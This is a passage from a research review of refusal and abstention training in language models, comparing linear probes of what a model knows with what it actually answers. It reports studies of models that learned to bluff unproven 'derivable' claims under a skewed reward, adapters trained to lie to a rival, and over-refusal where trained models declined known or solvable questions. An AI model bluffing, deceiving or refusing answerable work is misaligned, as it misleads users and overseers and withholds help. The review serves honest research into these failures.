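*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) edits the training answers to match what the model already knows, whereas SEAT leaves them unchanged. In its method, Recall Rewrite, a second language model splits each training answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The base model answers every question twice. The second model then removes any claim that those answers don't support consistently enough, and replaces the whole training answer with a refusal if too little remains.

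The removed claims can be true. One training answer included the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, but Qwen3-4B-Base gave 27% in all ten attempts. Recall Rewrite deleted the figure because training on it would teach the model to produce claims it hadn't learned.

Becker and colleagues tested refusals on three sets, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Precision is the share of refusals that were for unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. From precision and recall we can calculate how many answerable questions it refused and, if we assume that it refuses when a Gaussian score exceeds a threshold, the d′ between the two kinds of question.

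| Unanswerable questions | Training | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With false premises | Standard | 83.1% | 56.6% | 12% | 1.37 |
| With false premises | Recall Rewrite | 74.0% | 64.1% | 23% | 1.12 |
| About invented concepts | Standard | 79.0% | 43.9% | 12% | 1.04 |
| About invented concepts | Recall Rewrite | 71.4% | 66.3% | 27% | 1.05 |
| With some nouns replaced | Standard | 67.7% | 50.7% | 24% | 0.72 |
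| With some nouns replaced | Recall Rewrite | 62.6% | 79.1% | 47% | 0.88 |

Recall Rewrite refused more unanswerable questions, but also about twice as many answerable ones. The average d′ hardly changed, from 1.04 to 1.01. This suggests the model became more likely to refuse without getting much better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

Another experiment shows that the answers in the training data strongly affect refusals. Becker and colleagues trained three models on the same prompts, with 302 refusals in each training set, but varied the share of factual claims in the other answers that the base model knew. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on only known claims refused 214 times, compared with 13 for an equal mix and four for only unknown claims. The training answers with only unknown claims also contained fewer claims, so the share of known claims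 may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is very large.

Training on unfamiliar facts can therefore suppress refusals even when the training data include hundreds of examples of refusals. This may have contributed to the results of the SEAT experiments, where every ordinary training example required an answer. However, Becker and colleagues measured only the models' replies, and they don't mention LoRA in their training setup.

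### An "Unknown" option in the prompt

Changing the prompt can also make a model abstain more, without any training. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false, in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. Adding "Unknown" as a third option reduced accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, although every problem had a definite answer. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One reply included an explanation that "Cerulean" was being used as a placeholder for uncertainty.

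When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems on which they had abstained, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the models solved some of these problems and guessed the rest, they solved about 32% of them, because 0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66. The models had therefore abstained on some problems they could solve, but they may have been unable to solve most of them.

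Ling and colleagues attribute the effect to the model's late layers. They used a logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the hidden state at each layer as if that layer were the last. In three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B, adding the option raised the score of the token "Unknown" mainly in late layers. The increase was largest in the instruction-tuned version.

The paper concludes that the middle layers preserve the correct answer and the late layers override it. The logit lens analysis doesn't show this, because it tracked only "Unknown" and not the correct answer. The logit lens also tends to be unreliable in early layers, so almost any token preference would appear late. The other evidence comes from the models' written reasoning. When the models abstained, a separate classifier judged that their reasoning had reached the right answer in 40.6% of cases and the wrong one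 in 37.4%. These shares are too close to suggest that the models usually knew the answer.

The wording of the prompt matters for abstention training too. Before Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, telling it to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer cut its correct MMLU answers from 66.8% to 50.0%. Ling and colleagues found almost no effect on MMLU, possibly because they used newer models, let them reason before answering and offered "Unknown" as an option instead of giving an instruction. An adapter's effect on abstention can therefore be isolated only by comparing the adapted model with the original under the same prompt.

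### Lost information or a changed output rule

Of these results, only SEAT's projection suggests that training removes information about what a model knows, and this evidence is weak because the plots can't show whether the information was lost or moved. The model may still distinguish known from unknown questions, and a change in how it responds to that difference can explain the changes in abstention. Recall Rewrite's nearly constant d′ and the effect of an "Unknown" option both fit this explanation. Dynamic conflict is a different case because the model's knowledge changes, so the labels have to change too.

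Becker and colleagues also cite two studies of how models store and recall facts. Kaplan and colleagues (2026) attribute hallucinations after fine-tuning to interference with facts the model had already stored, which would be a real loss of knowledge. Calderon and colleagues (2026) find that models more often fail to recall a fact than to store it, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is gone.

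Refitting a probe on the original and adapted models could distinguish between these explanations for SEAT's LoRA adapters. One would label questions about real people and things as known or unknown for each model, using a prompt that makes both models answer. One would keep only the questions that have the same label in both models and are not in the adapter's training data. One would then train a probe on each model's hidden states at every layer, keeping all questions about the same person or thing in the same data split.

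If the frozen probe (trained on the original model) and the refit probe (retrained on the adapted model) both match the original AUC while the adapted model no longer abstains, the adapter has changed how the model uses the known/unknown information to produce its output. If only the refit probe matches, the information is still present but is represented differently. If the refit AUC falls at every layer, the adapter has removed at least the information that a linear probe can detect. The middle layers matter most, because a probe near the output may only detect whether the model is about to refuse.

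## Comparing probe readings with what the model does

Suppose repeated sampling shows that a base model knows the answers to 100 of 200 questions, and a developer then trains an adapter to make the model more cautious. The adapted model refuses 90 of the 100 unknown questions. It also refuses 40 of the known ones, which is a common side effect of abstention training. The table shows these invented results next to the readings of a frozen known/unknown probe.

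| In the base model | Adapted model's reply | Questions | Probe reads "known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | An answer | 60 | 55 |
| Known | "I don't know" | 40 | 34 |
| Unknown | An answer | 10 | 3 |
| Unknown | "I don't know" | 90 | 13 |

The probe still matches the old labels fairly well. It classifies 89 of the 100 known questions as known, but only 16 of the unknown ones. It is a much weaker guide to the new behaviour. Among the known questions, it classifies as known 92% of those the model answers and 85% of those it refuses.

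There are at least three possible explanations for the 34 questions that the probe reads as known but the model refuses:

- The adapted model can still produce the answers but withholds them.
- The adapter has damaged the model's knowledge, and the old probe is stale because it reads features of the question that haven't changed.
- The probe never detected knowledge. It reads the topic, and the known questions happen to be about famous people.

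Sampling answers while discouraging refusals can test whether the knowledge survived. For example, an experimenter could tell the model to always give its best guess, or begin its reply for it with "The answer is", and draw 30 answers per question. If the model is usually right on 31 of the 34 questions, it has retained those answers. If it is usually right on only five, it has probably lost the others, although the unusual prompt could also have caused the errors. Running the base model with the same prompt would show how much the prompt itself lowers accuracy.

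These samples also provide new known/unknown labels for refitting the probe on the adapted model. If the refit probe reads "unknown" on most of the 34 questions and the new labels agree, the frozen probe is stale. A shifted threshold is a less likely explanation in this example, because it would probably have made the frozen probe read "known" on more than 13 of the 90 refused unknown questions.

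A text-only classifier trained on the same labels can test whether the probe is detecting only the topic. If the classifier also labels nearly all of the 34 questions "known", the probe's readings are no evidence that the hidden state contains anything beyond the topic. The model may still know the answers, but the probe would then be right about these questions for a reason largely unrelated to the model's knowledge.

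### Disagreements without an adapter

Probe readings and behaviour can also disagree in an unadapted model. One forum author trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using SelfAware, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions. At about layer 15, a probe separated the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. By the author's counts, it also abstained on 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), so its abstentions were almost unrelated to the dataset's answerability labels.

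The author interprets the results to mean that the model represents answerability but often doesn't act on it. The probe may instead detect the type of question. SelfAware takes its answerable questions from existing sets such as TriviaQA, while its unanswerable ones, which include subjective and hypothetical questions, were collected separately. The wording alone might distinguish the two groups, and the author didn't run a text-only baseline. Abstaining on a trivia question may also be right if the model can't answer it correctly, and offering a view on a philosophical question isn't necessarily a confabulation.

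The unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further toward the "unanswerable" end of the direction than those it declined, which surprised the author. If the positions are roughly Gaussian, a random answered question would lie further along than a random declined one only about 59% of the time. This may be because the questions furthest along are the most philosophical, and chat models tend to answer those readily.

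Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, report another gap between hidden states and answers. They used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public, so they could count how often each entity appeared in the data. For facts about entities that appear only once, they report that the hidden states are 84% separable but the models express the facts only 54% of the time. The gap is smaller in larger models.

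These two percentages are hard to compare because one measures how well a classifier separates groups of hidden states and the other measures how often a model answers correctly. A classifier's 84% accuracy in separating two groups doesn't imply that the model has stored 84% of the facts. A fact can also appear in the training data without being learned. Showing that the model can recall more than it usually expresses would require getting it to produce the missing answers, for example with repeated sampling.

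### Models that learned to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, provide a better-controlled case. They used reinforcement learning on all of a model's parameters, not LoRA. The model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, received logic problems, each with a list of facts, a list of rules and a goal. It had to either answer "derivable" and prove that the goal follows from the facts, or answer "underivable" and list everything that does follow.

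The reward encouraged bluffing. A valid proof earned 1 point, but a claim of "derivable" without a valid proof still earned 0.6. In one run, a correct list for an underivable goal earned 0.621. The model's lists were right about 77% of the time, so an honest attempt earned 0.48 on average, less than a bluff. Before training, the model gave the honest verdict on about 99% of the underivable goals. This fell to about 1% after 40 training steps and to zero after 60.

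Before the reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe at the last prompt token to separate derivable goals from underivable ones. They then applied it unchanged to the trained models. The table covers the runs that started from the two original fine-tuned models and collapsed, meaning the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of underivable goals.

| | Easier problems | Harder problems |
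|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 10 | 6 |
| Probe accuracy before training | 99% | 90% |
| Frozen AUC | 0.92–0.99 | 0.895–0.953 |
| Frozen accuracy | 50.8–72.5% | 50.8–65.8% |
| Refit accuracy | 97.5–98.8% | 88.3–90.4% |

The frozen probe still ranked the two kinds of goal well, but its threshold of zero, above which a score means "derivable", no longer separated them. On the easier problems, derivable goals averaged between +22 and +27 in the collapsed runs, and underivable ones between +2 and +13. In the runs that stayed honest, underivable goals averaged between −9 and −18. Training had therefore moved the underivable goals past the threshold and most of the way toward the derivable ones. With the old threshold, the probe called 55% to 98% of underivable goals derivable, much as the model did. Someone who looked only at these yes-or-no readings might have concluded that the model could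 no longer tell the two kinds apart.

This is good evidence that the information survived. A collapsed model gives nearly every problem the same verdict, so the probe can't be ranking problems by the verdict the model is about to give. The probe is also unlikely to be ranking them by topic, because each underivable problem is a copy of a derivable one with a single symbol changed in one rule.

The information may have survived partly because it was still useful during training. A valid proof received a higher reward than an unproved claim, so the model still benefited from working out how to derive a goal. A model trained to reply "I don't know" gets no reward for working out answers to the questions it refuses. The probe results also come from one small model on one kind of synthetic problem.

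Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment on abstention is closer to over-refusal, although they didn't use a probe there. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K's word problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so an answer earned on average

0.701 − 0.299λ

which is zero at λ ≈ 2.34. When they set the penalty to four times that value, both runs ended with the model abstaining on at least 99% of the held-out problems, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

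The trained model could probably still solve many of these problems. Its accuracy on the training problems it answered rose to between 77% and 80% before it stopped answering. No one tested this by discouraging refusals afterwards.

Bottman and Oblomkov also describe a study by Shi and colleagues (2026) that is even more relevant to known/unknown probes. Supervised fine-tuning had damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", but probes still separated answerable from unanswerable questions, including probes trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one. Unanswerable questions are not the same as facts that a model hasn't learned, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish how well a known/unknown probe would work.

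### Behaviour can change long before hidden states do

Whether the information survives may depend on how long training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied this with an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways. They trained small transformers on the full grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only some of the expansion rules.

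In the main experiment, Luo and colleagues kept three of the six rules for each symbol. At first, about half of the expansions in the model's output used deleted rules, but this share soon fell to nearly zero. To see whether the hidden states had changed too, they replaced one expansion in a sequence with an equivalent from a deleted rule and compared the hidden states for the original and altered sequences. These stayed almost identical after the model had stopped using the deleted rules, and began to diverge only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

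The model could also still use the deleted rules when processing the context. When the rules appeared in the context but not in the correct continuation, its predictions stayed close to the best possible until the hidden states started to diverge.

The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate η:

time until the behaviour stops ∝ 1/η

time until the representation degrades ∝ 1/η²

Halving the learning rate about doubles the number of steps the model takes to stop using the deleted rules, but about quadruples the number it takes to lose their representations. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower loss of representations to accumulated noise from the parameter updates. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, sped up this loss, and a penalty for moving away from the original parameters delayed or prevented it. They found a similar gap between the two changes in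 a transformer that they trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on only one.

Most LoRA training is short and may end before the slow change begins, but there are two reasons for caution. First, Luo and colleagues' new training data left out the deleted rules, whereas abstention training includes the questions the model should refuse and assigns them new targets. Second, their similarity measure compares two hidden states from the same version of the model. If training shifted or rotated all the hidden states together, the measure could stay near 1 while a frozen probe failed.

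### When two labels agree on every training example

A probe's reading can also differ from the model's behaviour because the probe's training data didn't determine which of two properties it would detect. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the other number.

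| Who asks | Secret number | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On allies' questions, the secret number and the intended answer are always the same, so a truth probe trained only on these questions may just as well detect the intended answer. On rivals' questions, the two labels are always opposite, so every pair of examples that the probe orders correctly under one label is in the wrong order under the other. Its AUC for the truth and its AUC for the intended answer therefore add up to 1, and a probe that detects the intended answer well will have an AUC near 0 for the truth.

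Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train LoRA adapters to play the game, then trained probes on the adapted models' hidden states. The table gives AUCs for final-layer probes that predict the truth when a rival asks.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger steps or batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
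| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The two models with false-answer rates near 50% had learned to tell rivals the same number whatever the secret was. The probe trained only on allies did not invert for these models, so inversion isn't inevitable. The training labels fit both interpretations, and the probe can end up closer to either.

The perfect AUCs in the last column call for caution because those probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled examples of deception that a developer often won't have. The system prompt also contains the secret number, so the probe may detect a copy of the input, which doesn't exist when a model has to recall a fact from memory.

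The same problem can affect known/unknown probes. If a base model answers every known question in the training set and refuses every unknown one, "known" and "will answer" are the same label. An adapter that makes the model refuse known questions separates the two labels. If the probe then outputs "unknown" for the refused questions, it may have been detecting whether the model would answer. To avoid this, the training set should include enough exceptions, such as known questions that the model refuses and unknown ones that it answers with confabulations.

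Refitting doesn't solve the problem if the new training set has the same gap. Jayabahu also tested the unadapted Llama-3.1-8B with 14 variants of the system prompt. Probes refit for each variant, using only allies' questions, had AUCs for the truth between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals' questions. A single frozen probe from a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, the refit probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfectly accurate on held-out questions from allies. A low refit AUC is therefore evidence of lost information only if the training data separate the label from its alternatives.

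### Pushing a hidden state toward refusal

All of this evidence is about what a probe can detect. Moving the hidden state along a direction tests whether that direction affects the reply. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei ran this test on Qwen3-1.7B, using the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers on ConfabQA. Kazei added a multiple of the direction to the hidden state at the last prompt token, then let the model generate its reply as usual.

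The table shows results for 30 questions of each kind, with push sizes given relative to the average length of the hidden state. A "refusal opening" means the first token is one of a few that typically begin a refusal, such as "As". Qwen3-1.7B again graded its own replies, and a blind regrade by a Claude model agreed with its labels.

| Original reply | No push | Toward refusal (0.9×) | Away from refusal (1.2×) |
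|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 10% refusal openings, 0% refusals | 97% refusal openings, 30% refusals | 0% refusal openings, 10% refusals |
| Refusal | 100% refusals | 100% refusals | 17% refusals, 77% wrong answers |
| Right answer | 100% right | 57% right, 30% wrong | 93% right, 7% wrong |

Steering the model toward refusal made nearly every confabulation open like a refusal, but only about a third became refusals. The others began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. With twice the steering strength, all of them opened like refusals, but still only 30% were refusals.

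Kazei then made the model start its reply with the opening words of a refusal, without changing the hidden state. About a third of the replies again became refusals. The push therefore seems only to select the opening words, and the model then continues as it would after the same words from any other source.

Pushing in the opposite direction, away from refusal, supports this interpretation. The model kept 93% of its right answers, and its refusals mostly became confabulations, with only about two of the 30 refused questions getting a right answer. If the direction controlled access to knowledge, this push should have either damaged right answers or turned many refusals into right answers.

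On Qwen, however, the experiment could hardly have had any other result. As the paper describes it, the push comes after the last of the model's 28 layers, where only a final normalisation and the output matrix remain. Later tokens can't attend to a value there, so the push can affect the rest of the reply only through the first token. Testing whether a refusal direction also affects recall would require a push in an earlier layer, which Kazei leaves to future work.

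The questions are also a poor test of withheld knowledge, because all of Qwen's refusals in ConfabQA were on events after its training cutoff and it may have had little to withhold. When the push made the model answer about 25 of the refused questions, roughly 8% of its answers were right, compared with 28% for the post-cutoff questions it had answered without the push. These refusals seem to have been mostly appropriate, unlike the 40 refusals of known questions in the invented example.

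Kazei also got similar results with two other directions, a feature from a sparse autoencoder and a vector optimised to produce refusal openings, although the three directions are 50° to 81° apart. On Qwen, random vectors of the same length had no such effect when the added vector was no longer than the hidden state.

On Gemma 2 2B, Kazei pushed the hidden state at layer 19, so the change could affect later layers and tokens. Pushes of 0.31 and 0.92 times the hidden state's length turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. A push several times longer than the hidden state reached 87%, but vectors of that size can disrupt a model regardless of their direction. Pushing the other way with vectors no longer than the hidden state left at least 26 of 30 refusals in place. For Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei had only 12 confabulations, too few for a clear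 result.

Changing a model's activations upstream of a probe also changes the probe's input. To reduce confident errors, *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) uses a linear probe in a middle layer to estimate whether a confident answer is wrong. The probe's score controls an intervention in later layers only, so that the hidden states the probe reads still resemble its training data.

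### Training stated confidence to match a probe

When a probe detects errors that the model's answers don't flag, a developer may want to train the model to flag them. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* proposes a LoRA method for this. In seven of the eight models it tested, linear probes separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.88. But the models' stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%.

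Stated confidence could still be useful for ranking answers even with an average this high. If it were 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, it would rank them perfectly.

The method trains a probe on the model's own hidden states, converts the probe's output into a confidence level for each question, and trains the adapter to produce that level. Agreement between the probe and the model's stated confidence is then no longer independent evidence that either is right, because the model was trained to match the probe. Both need testing against the correctness of answers to new questions. If the probe detects a question's topic rather than whether the answer is correct, the model may just learn to express less confidence about certain topics.

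*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) includes a control that would help here. The paper trains one rank-16 LoRA adapter on Gemma 3 4B to state how consistently the model answers a question when asked repeatedly, and a second with the same settings and data but with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions. If both adapters improve stated confidence equally, the improvement can't come from learning which questions deserve which confidence level.

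The paper's planned experiment, which excluded questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, failed. The paper attributes the failure to the lack of variety in the remaining targets. A later version, which the paper describes as a rescue, was trained on all 2,000 questions, including 893 for which the most common answer was wrong. The researchers chose this change after seeing the first result, so its effect needs confirmation on new data. Still, a model would plausibly struggle to learn when to express doubt from examples that contain little of it.

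Probe-targeted training need not ruin the probe. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a study by Fel and colleagues (2026) in which a probe stayed largely reliable when its score entered the training, as long as no gradient passed through it. Probe-targeted training uses the score only as a fixed target for the reply, so the probe may stay reliable here too. Re-testing the frozen probe on the adapted model would still be sensible.

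### Decodable does not mean used

An accurate probe shows that a property can be computed from the hidden state, but not that the model's later layers compute it. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse depends on u·h, where h is the hidden state and u is a direction that later layers use, while a probe computes the score w·h. Adding αw to the hidden state changes the probe's score by α‖w‖² and changes u·h by α(u·w). If u = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), adding αw changes the probe's score without affecting refusals, even if the probe has an AUC of 1.

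A direction can separate two kinds of answers well and still have little effect on what the model does. When Kazei refit the refusal probe on the exact hidden states modified in the experiment, the new direction separated refusals from wrong answers as well as any other direction did, but pushing along it had the weakest effect. Pushing along the correctness direction had no clear effect on Qwen's answers. The few answers that changed were mostly on the same borderline questions, and they changed about equally often whichever way Kazei pushed.

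Pushing the hidden state along a direction can change the reply even if the model doesn't rely on that direction in ordinary use. Removing only the hidden state's component along that direction would better test whether ordinary refusals depend on it.

| Check | What a positive result adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with refusals discouraged | The adapted model can still produce the answer | Whether the probe detects this ability |
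| Refit probe, with exceptions in its training set | The property is still linearly readable | Whether the model uses it |
| Text-only baseline that does worse than the probe | The hidden state provides more than the baseline finds in the wording | Whether the extra information is about knowledge or the upcoming reply |
| Push along the direction, compared with random directions | The direction can change the reply | Whether ordinary replies depend on it |
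| Forcing the opening words | How much of a push's effect the first words explain | What made the model choose those words |

Only sampling tests the adapted model's knowledge without relying on a probe or a direction, so it is the first check to run on the 34 refused questions.
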